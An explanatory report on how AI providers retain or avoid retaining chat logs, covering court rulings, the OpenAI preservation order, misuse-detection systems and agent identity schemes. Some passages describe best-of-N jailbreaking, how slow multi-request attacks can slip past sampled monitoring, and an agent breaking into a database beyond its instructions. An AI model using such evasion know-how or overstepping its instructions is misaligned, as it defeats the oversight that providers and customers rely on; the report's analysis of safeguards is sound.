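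A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in April 2024, went further on IP addresses. It concerned a French authority that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted files illegally. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of file sharers, and the authority asked internet companies for the matching names. Illegal file sharing isn't usually a serious crime, so retaining IP addresses for this purpose looked unlawful under the 2020 ruling.

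The full Court allowed states to require general retention of IP addresses to fight even ordinary crime, provided that the way companies store them rules out precise conclusions about people's private lives. Companies must keep IP addresses, names, and traffic and location data strictly apart through effective technical separation. The authority may match an IP address to a name only to identify a suspect. If repeated matches could reveal something about the person, such as the kind of films they watch, a court or independent body must review the next step before the authority takes it.

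Critics saw the 2024 ruling as a retreat, with some justification, because it allowed general retention for much less serious offences. But it also made storage design part of the legal test, so keeping the same list of IP addresses can be lawful or unlawful depending on what other data someone could link it to in the database.

### Does this apply to logs a company chooses to keep?

These rulings do not directly apply to chatbot providers. They limit what a state may order, and nobody ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to keep years of chats. They also interpret a directive on electronic communications in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a chatbot may not count as a communications service under that directive because its users write to software.

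The underlying reasoning still applies to companies through the GDPR. In December 2023 the Court ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had copied information about people's discharged debts from a public register. The register deleted the entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. The Court held that SCHUFA couldn't keep them longer than the register did. In October 2024, in a case brought by the activist Max Schrems, it ruled that Meta couldn't target advertising using all the personal data it had gathered, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data.

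Neither company was acting for the police, and advertising is a weaker justification than preventing violence. A provider that keeps every chat for 30 days to catch attacks has a much better case than Meta had. It would have more trouble defending keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely in case one of them becomes evidence. Governments made a similar argument for the 2006 directive.

Keeping chat logs is easier to defend than keeping phone records in one respect, because confiding in a chatbot is more of a choice than having a phone, as a prosecutor could also argue in the United States, and many users like having a history. But a chat log contains what the person wrote, whereas telephone companies kept only the circumstances of a call. In 2014 the Court gave weight to the fact that the directive did not require companies to keep content. A European law obliging chatbot companies to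 keep all conversations for the police would therefore start from a weaker position than the directive that the Court annulled.

The 2024 ruling suggests a more modest way to recognise banned users who come back, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A provider could keep banned users' sign-up details and IP addresses in a separate store that contains no conversations, and use them only for this purpose. The store would still need a time limit and a way to correct mistakes.

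### The order to keep deleted chats

Keeping and deleting data conflicted most directly in an American copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of the conversations from its Free, Plus and Pro plans since December 2023.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. When the publishers renewed their request in May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang,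 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later. It argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang replied with a hypothetical in which someone uses ChatGPT to get Times articles past the paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If users who did this are more likely to delete their chats, the remaining conversations will understate the copying, however many billions there are. Investigators have the same problem in Mark's case.

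OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), and complained that it overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright.

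That inference is plausible, but people also delete chats about illness, money and marriages, and they almost certainly outnumber the people covering up paywall evasion. To preserve the few relevant deletions, OpenAI had to preserve all the others.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data lasted from 13 May until 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it by agreement between the parties, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI describes this as data from April to September 2025, presumably because some chats that users deleted in April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. According to OpenAI, only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data.

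The agreement let OpenAI stop preserving saved data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It gives no reason, but the GDPR is probably why. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member-state law, not orders from a court in New York. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for defending legal claims, but it would have had difficulty using that to justify keeping the deleted chats of millions of uninvolved Europeans.

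The publishers had listed nearly 90 website domains, many of them small news sites. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with those domains, regardless of where the requests came from. This measure was far narrower than the original order and looks much more like the targeted retention that the EU's court prefers.

### Twenty million conversations

In July 2025 the publishers also asked the court for a sample of 120 million chats to read. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

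This would have exposed far fewer people but left one side in charge of the search. On 7 November, Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations containing no copied articles were also relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding no rule that requires a judge to choose the least intrusive way of producing evidence.

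OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Judge Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that the company held them lawfully. An EU court would probably have put more weight on what users expected when they sent those messages.

OpenAI drew the 20 million chats at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They did not come from the deleted conversations that OpenAI was later ordered to save. The sampled period ended months before that order, and the law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats.

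| Type of use | Order to save deleted data (2025) | Sample of 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Included, except deleted and temporary chats |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Excluded |
| API without zero data retention | Covered | Excluded |
| API with zero data retention | Exempt | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Excluded |

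The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it barred OpenAI from deleting stored data and OpenAI had stored nothing for them. Ordinary users did not have that option, and even their temporary chats left a copy that the order required OpenAI to keep.

The court relied on several protections for the people in the sample. The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the company removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that only the lawyers could see it. These safeguards help, but a smaller sample does not protect a person whose chat is in it.

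In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That figure would bring the total close to the 120 million the publishers had originally wanted. In the same order, she called for a way to remove identifying details from these logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

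By then the two sides were fighting over the safeguards themselves. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) that the company had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of the logs they requested, and blanked out so much of the sample that it was "unusable". A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). These are one side's accusations, but the difficulty behind them is real, since removing a name from a chat may protect its user but also remove the byline that would show whose article ChatGPT had copied.

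### Do the duties really conflict?

The law requires much less than companies sometimes suggest. The AI Act requires a record of events in certain systems, and the GDPR requires a reason and a time limit for keeping each kind of personal data. A provider can satisfy both if it keeps the records in separate stores, documents what each store is for, and deletes each on its own schedule. Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating all logs as a single set that a provider must either keep or destroy.

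For a high-risk agent, that could mean keeping an event log for six months. The log would identify the user by a code instead of a name and leave out conversation text unless the particular risk required it. The provider would store the agent's memory separately and delete it when the user asked. It would keep flagged conversations and their scores in a third store, where both would expire together. If there were a lawsuit, the provider would copy the relevant records into a sealed store and continue normal deletion everywhere else.

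Separating the three stores does little to protect privacy, however, if any employee can use the code in the event log to look up a user's name and then open that user's memory. The coded log also remains personal data as long as the company can link it back to the person, so the GDPR still applies. And a company that copies a flagged chat into its safety store must account for that copy when it receives an erasure request.

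A good design wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's problem in 2025, because Wang's order overrode the deletion schedule of every store it reached. Separate stores would have made it easier to preserve part of the data and argue against preserving the rest, but no design can exempt a provider from an order by a court with jurisdiction over it, unless the provider doesn't hold the data. A multinational company can also face a court in one country that forbids deletion and a regulator in another that demands it. In OpenAI's case, it took an agreement between the parties to exempt most European data.

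Separate stores also can't preserve evidence that nobody yet knows is evidence. If Mark deletes his chats and Ruth takes nearly six months to realise what happened, any event log the provider had to keep might still show that his assistant emailed her on a certain morning, but the messages would be gone. To guarantee that they survived, a law would have to make providers keep the deleted letters of everyone else who had asked for help with a romance. The EU's court has spent more than a decade rejecting laws that required similar retention of much less revealing data.

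## Can misuse be detected without the provider holding the conversations?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider discards prompts and outputs as soon as it has processed them, so it cannot give them to a court or review them when someone spreads an attack over many requests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on this problem. By the autumn, both were offering businesses a system in which the customer holds the stored conversations and software searches them for misuse.

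### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts to its most capable models, and their outputs, be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The rule covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The terms for other models did not change. A company could turn retention on in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR in the rest.

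Besides espionage, Anthropic's main example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. But a provider can catch this without keeping any text, by counting how often a customer's requests set off a classifier. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results, even for ZDR customers, so it wouldn't have to retain any more data to do this. Espionage is a better argument for the rule because its separate steps may never set off a classifier.

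By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes each conversation after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires keeping it.

Many businesses found this difficult to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds another holder of its sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because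 Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions.

InfoQ (2026) describes the dispute among users of Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs many companies' models on Amazon's cloud. Some teams had chosen Bedrock because of where their data stayed, but had to turn on a data-sharing setting to use the new models. Three days later, Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke everyone's access to both models, citing a US export control directive. Teams that had turned on the setting for a whole account then had to turn it off to restore zero data retention (ZDR). The models later returned, and Anthropic now says data retained through Bedrock stays with AWS.

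Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. Its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, acknowledged that the rule could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The report also called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### OpenAI's alternative

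On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

Under this design, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review and report.

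OpenAI began the rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the implementation guide by the consultancy Convective. The system saves an interaction only when a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location.

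On that description, a slow attack could leave very little evidence. Suppose an attacker sends 40 requests that look harmless, no classifier refers any of them, and the system samples one request in 100. There is a 67% chance that it stores none of the 40, and a 6% chance that it stores two or more, the minimum needed to see a connection. OpenAI could improve these odds by referring requests on weaker signs of misuse or by sampling some customers more heavily, but either change would mean storing more text.

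OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September. It published the implementation guide, but there is no clear sign that the white paper has appeared.

### Anthropic changes course

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Eight of them were members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said the eight had worked out who would hold the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

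EFS lets a customer keep monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also look for stolen credentials, which may be the feature banks want most, because a thief's requests look like the bank's own. Flags go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Customers must opt in separately to their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

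*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), when the system finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load this into the software it already uses for alerts. The system can also flag an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

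As of early December 2026, the June rule is still the default for Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2, and sets a 30-day minimum. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with ZDR while they wait for EFS, but only for internal applications. For Bedrock customers, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets an end date of 31 December 2026.

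This temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the August risk report. Less than a month after calling retention essential, Anthropic let some customers go without retention for months, before the replacement was ready. Anthropic can answer that its real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, that it can still ban them, and that it can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it. These safeguards are reasonable, but the company could have offered them in June.

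| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company providing access | The customer, or OpenAI in an option under development | The customer, if it opts in |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it turns this on; OpenAI's key alone then can't unlock the text | The customer, if it opts in |
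| What runs the analysis | Automated systems, with human reviewers for flagged text | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google for access through their services |
| Who receives an alert, and in what detail | Safety staff, who can open the flagged text | The customer, in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer, without prompts or responses |
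| Who can ban | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| How a customer appeals | No special procedure announced; staff can reread the text | It can choose to send OpenAI relevant information | No special procedure announced; the customer investigates the flag itself |

AWS keeps traffic from most OpenAI models on Bedrock only if a classifier flags it, and then for up to 30 days. It keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 unless the customer is exempt, and AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic. A business can therefore face different rules depending on which model it uses and which company sells that model.

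### How software could read what staff can't

A monitoring program has to read the text unencrypted, wherever the customer keeps it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that a company's employees can't see a conversation from a promise that its systems can't. Three techniques could back the promise about employees with more than company policy.

One option is to let the customer manage the encryption keys. Typically, software encrypts each record with its own small key, then encrypts that key with a master key in the customer's key service. To read the record, the software must ask the key service to unlock the small key. The customer can log or refuse these requests. A thief who copies the storage gets only encrypted text. But after the key service unlocks a record's key, whoever controls the monitoring software could still copy the record.

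A secure enclave can prevent that copying. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the memory it uses. An administrator with full control of the server can shut down a program in the enclave, but shouldn't be able to read its data. Engineers call this approach confidential computing.

The customer also needs to know that the right program is running in the enclave, perhaps thousands of miles away. Remote attestation provides a way to check. Suppose the honest engineer's employer, an oil company, stores its AI conversations under its own keys:

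1. The provider gives the oil company the fingerprint of its monitoring program, calculated with a hash function like the one used for tamper-evident logs.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a public key, which it can share, and a matching secret key, which never leaves the enclave.
4. The processor produces a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in.
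5. The oil company's key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
6. If both are correct, the key service encrypts the key to the conversations so that only the program in the enclave can use it.
7. The program reads the conversations and sends out only a category and a severity.

If the provider substituted a program that also emailed the conversations to its staff, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key.

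A short alert also limits how much a malicious program could leak. With ten categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 50 possible values, so it can carry at most about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50), or roughly one letter of text. Leaking a 3,000-character page would take thousands of alerts, which the oil company would notice if it received a copy of each one. This protection works only if the program has no other way to send data out.

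### What the customer still has to trust

The oil company must trust the chip maker, whose signature is the only evidence that the enclave is genuine. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, which makes it impractical for most thieves. But the company running the data centre has that access, and the enclave is supposed to keep that company out.

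Software updates are a more routine problem. A provider that discovers a new kind of attack will want to update its classifier quickly, and every update changes the fingerprint. The oil company can delay the update until someone has checked it, which leaves a gap in the monitoring, or approve it automatically, which means trusting the provider again. The fingerprint also doesn't show what the program does. Publishing the code would let customers inspect it, but attackers could use it to practise avoiding detection. An independent auditor could instead inspect the code in private and publish the fingerprints of the versions it approves.

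In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about using confidential computing for safety checks, Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure. But neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions enclaves or attestation, so customers shouldn't assume that either product uses them.

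In late August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff couldn't see, or what it would count as unsafe. Neither had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since explained in its implementation guide where the records go and how the keys work. The two announcements give no detection rates or false-alarm rates, so customers can't tell how much misuse the systems catch. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the architecture is feasible and that verification is the hard part, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

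It is also unclear whether someone who sues OpenAI or Anthropic could obtain conversations from a customer's storage. In US civil cases, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider could argue that it has none of these. The plaintiff could reply that the provider's software can unlock the records and, in OpenAI's case, that the company keeps an index of them.

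Either new system could make it easier for a customer's legal opponents to obtain its employees' prompts. A bank with true ZDR may have had no copies of these prompts, but a bank using either new system could have up to 30 days of them in its own storage, where they could be subpoenaed. Convective therefore advises customers to include these records in their retention policies.

### Reporting patterns instead of people

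A provider can also analyse many conversations and show its staff only what large groups of them have in common. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early system for this. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other identifying details. Clio uses embeddings to group similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, then has Claude check the remaining descriptions for private details. An analyst might see the description "writing product descriptions for online shops" and the group's size, but not the conversations.

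Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Such false alarms are easier to see in a group of conversations than one at a time because they recur for the same innocent reason.

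Anthropic later used Clio for research as well as safety. In February 2025, it published the first report of its Economic Index, which used Clio to estimate what kinds of work people do with Claude. A threat report published that April listed Clio among the techniques the company had used to find misuse.

Clio reduces what staff see, but it still needs stored conversations, and Anthropic left organisations with ZDR out of the analysis. A group description also can't identify an offender. If a fraud syndicate gave hundreds of workers the same script, Clio might find a group of offshore engineers writing to widows. To stop Mark, someone at Anthropic would then have to look up the accounts in that group, which could include the honest engineer's.

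Counts from a large group can reveal something about one person. Suppose a provider publishes that 1,000 employees of a company asked about leaving an abusive partner, and the next day publishes 1,001. A manager who knows that only one new employee joined the service that day can guess that this employee asked. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to the published numbers. Adding or removing one person's data then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the provider chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the manager learns very little about whether the new employee asked.

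That guarantee also hides individual offenders, because a calculation that barely changes when one person's data is removed can't depend much on what that person did. Differentially private counts could show that romance fraud is increasing, but they couldn't identify Mark.

### When the customer is the offender

The studio in China that used Claude to play thousands of fake dating profiles was itself the customer. If it had used EFS, the evidence would have been in its own storage and the alert would have gone to its own staff. It could have ignored the alert or used it to learn which behaviour the system detected.

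Even when a provider has detected misuse, warning the customer can help those responsible evade enforcement. Under the process in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly look high-risk receives an error and a warning email. OpenAI usually waits seven days before cutting off access if the requests continue. The company can use that time to find the employee or end user responsible or, if it is dishonest, to change its methods or move to another account.

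OpenAI and Anthropic both limit zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible customers, and a customer such as a bank is much more likely to have a rogue employee or a stolen key than to be a criminal enterprise. In those cases, the bank's security team is the right recipient for the alert because it can find out which employee or device sent the requests. The providers can also take some action themselves. OpenAI sees an alert's category and severity and can decide on a ban, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request.

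This reply weakens as more organisations qualify. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer temporary ZDR to their own business customers, and is working to extend this to more products. Anthropic may know much less about those customers than about a large bank. Its announcement also doesn't specify what Anthropic learns when EFS sends an alert to a customer. If it learns nothing, it can't tell when a customer repeatedly ignores alerts.

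A dishonest customer could also delete the stored records. OpenAI might notice from its index that a record was missing, and would then have a reason to investigate or suspend the account, but it couldn't recover the text from the index. If the index included a fingerprint of each record, OpenAI could also detect changes. Neither measure would help the police much if the customer deleted everything and left.

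### Attacks that cross customers

The person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts could be caught only by someone who connected the accounts. Under the June rule, Anthropic can analyse text from different customers together, at least when it holds the text. That comparison becomes much harder if each customer keeps its own records, encrypted with its own keys. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, so an attacker who uses one account through Amazon and another through Google might split the evidence between the two companies.

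Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether EFS can compare different customers' accounts. Comparing accounts within one organisation would be useful to a bank with hundreds of employees, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who used stolen keys from five different banks.

Instead of sharing conversations, the software could compare embeddings across customers, as the monitor built by Brown and colleagues did. But that monitor also needed excerpts of the text. Embeddings aren't anonymous either, since researchers have reconstructed much of a text from its embedding alone. An enclave that several customers trusted could read the excerpts and release only a warning, but the customers would first have to agree on the program it runs and on any updates.

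Providers could also exchange simpler signs of an attack, such as a stolen key, a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. This would catch only attackers who reuse their tools. Whether missing the others matters depends on where serious offenders work. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh would have been beyond the reach of EFS only if the person had obtained them through eligible organisations. Opening an ordinary account is much easier, but stolen business credentials are a more worrying route.

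### Contesting a category and a number

Suppose OpenAI tells a hospital that its account has produced a "biological, high severity" signal. A hospital that studies infectious diseases might produce such signals every week. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations to check whether the classifier made a mistake, so they must rely on the hospital's explanation or on the signals themselves, which may be wrong for the same reason every time.

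The hospital is in a much better position than an ordinary user who loses an account. It receives the full alert, has the conversations and can talk to the researcher who wrote them. If it wants to appeal, it could remove patients' names and send OpenAI only the few relevant conversations instead of a month of them.

However, a customer that chooses what to send can leave out incriminating records. The Moscow procurement manager could have sent the harmless supplier lists and withheld the briefings about avoiding trade controls. OpenAI could ask for every record that contributed to the alert and use its index to check that none was missing. Some honest customers couldn't comply, because the law may forbid a hospital or law firm from sharing the text. They would need an outside reviewer with permission to read it, and neither company's announcement mentions one.

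Gogia argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigating to the customer. A large bank already has a team for this work, but a company with twenty employees may have nobody who can judge whether an alert about offensive cyber activity was caused by a break-in or a student on work experience. The employee being investigated may also prefer a reviewer at Anthropic to a manager in the same office.

### Why consumers don't get this

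OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers, so people with free or personal ChatGPT subscriptions keep their existing settings. Anthropic likewise offers EFS only to organisations. People who use personal accounts to discuss private matters, such as their health or marriages, therefore get less protection from provider staff than the customers these systems cover.

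There are practical reasons for this. Most people have no cloud storage account, key service or security team. Many also want years of searchable chat history, which a system that stores nothing can't provide. And an alert that goes only to the user makes no sense if the user is the offender. If Mark had EFS, he himself would receive the notice that his account showed signs of romance fraud.

A consumer version could use only part of the business design. OpenAI's option to store encrypted text on its own servers could in principle work with a key on the user's phone, and an enclave could scan the text without showing it to staff. The user would need a way to recover the key after losing the phone. The provider itself would have to receive the alert, and if suspicion were high enough, someone would have to be able to read the conversation or at least identify the user.

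## Can a user stay anonymous until misuse is shown?

Ruth will never see a provider's log. She has Mark's emails and a false name, and she can't tell from them whether an agent wrote to her or which company runs it. The operator of a website under attack by an agent may have little more than a network address. To find out more, both have to persuade a company, the police or a court to search records for them.

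An agent could instead carry proof that a person is responsible for it. Including the user's name in the proof would reveal it to everyone the agent dealt with, though hardly any of them would ever have a complaint. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have been designing ways to hide the name until somebody shows good reason to reveal it.

### Labels that outsiders can read

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three kinds of measure for finding out who uses agents and for what. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and needn't store anything. Activity logs let investigators reconstruct events later. Both mostly help the provider and the services the agent uses. The third measure, agent identifiers, is the only one that someone like Ruth might see for herself.

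An identifier might be a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. Its designer must decide which actions carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that an agent was involved. It can also link to an "agent card", which lists details such as the agent's developer, permissions and user. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that the card also list past incidents, either for one running copy of an agent or for all the agents a user runs.

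Chan and colleagues did not recommend introducing these measures immediately. If agents take over much of what people do online, information about an agent becomes information about its user, and a few large companies will hold most of it. Governments or the companies could then use it for surveillance. Useful services might also refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from an approved provider, which would push users towards approved providers no matter how much data those providers log.

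Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. An independent body could issue them for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. Investigators would have to show a compelling need, get an outside adjudicator's approval, or both before they could see records that name a user.

Since 2024, companies have mostly built the parts that help businesses trust agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several systems for shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns a user's approval into a signed mandate for the contents of one transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate an agent, and OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) mentions Web Bot Auth, which automated programs use to sign their requests to websites.

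China has gone furthest with general identifiers. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the country released seven national standards covering how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The standards are guidance, but China Central Television reported in July that more than 2,000 agents in key industries had already received identity codes. *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (厦门日报, 2026) reports that on 18 September a centre in Xiamen began a trial of a network that registers agents and checks their identities. Beijing had started one earlier. An official at the state research academy behind the network said people need to know an agent's identity, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

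### Proving whom an agent works for

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often log in as their users, so the service can't tell agent from user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to give an agent limited authority that the service can check. The method extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

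Their design uses three tokens, which are small, digitally signed files:

- **User ID token:** the identity provider, such as Google, describes the person.
- **Agent ID token:** this identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits.
- **Delegation token:** the user signs this one. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their fingerprints, and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

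Suppose the honest engineer tells his agent to book a flight home for no more than £300. The airline checks the signatures, confirms with the identity provider that the user and the agent are genuine, and compares the booking with the limit. If a malicious website tricks the agent into choosing a £900 ticket, the airline can refuse the sale.

South and colleagues think ordinary language is too imprecise for such limits, because people interpret phrases like "private emails" differently. They want a language model to translate the user's wishes into fixed rules about which files, sites or accounts the agent may use, and the user to check those rules before they take effect.

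| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The airline | That an agent is booking, what it may spend, and whatever the tokens reveal about the engineer |
| The identity provider | Who the engineer is, which agents he has registered, and which services check their tokens |
| The agent's provider | His prompts and what the agent does |
| An outsider whom the agent harms | Only what one of the others passes on |

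The identity provider is the main privacy problem because it takes part in every login and can follow the engineer's agent from the airline to the pharmacy to the bank. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for him, which would stop the services from linking their records of him, but the identity provider could still track him. Verifiable credentials would protect him more. These are signed statements that he holds himself and can show to a service without involving the identity provider each time.

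*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, describes how investigators could trace a signed token back through the chain of delegation to a legal entity and the human behind it if an agent causes harm. But the token leads only to the identity the user signed in with, which in Mark's case might be a free email account in a false name.

### A name that only trustees can reveal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but a registry holds the owner's name. The paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could do the same for agents and reveal a name when someone needs it. But the intermediary could look up anyone at any time, and a thief who broke into its records would get every name.

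A group signature reduces what everyone has to trust. A member of a group signs a message, and other people can check that some member signed it without learning which one. The scheme has four steps:

1. **Join.** The user proves his identity to an issuer and receives a secret signing key. The issuer records his name next to a member number.
2. **Sign.** His agent signs each message with the key. In a typical design, the signature contains his member number in encrypted form, along with a mathematical proof that the hidden number belongs to a real member.
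3. **Verify.** Anyone can check the proof using the group's public key.
4. **Open.** An opener, who holds a different secret key, decrypts the member number. The issuer can then look up the name.

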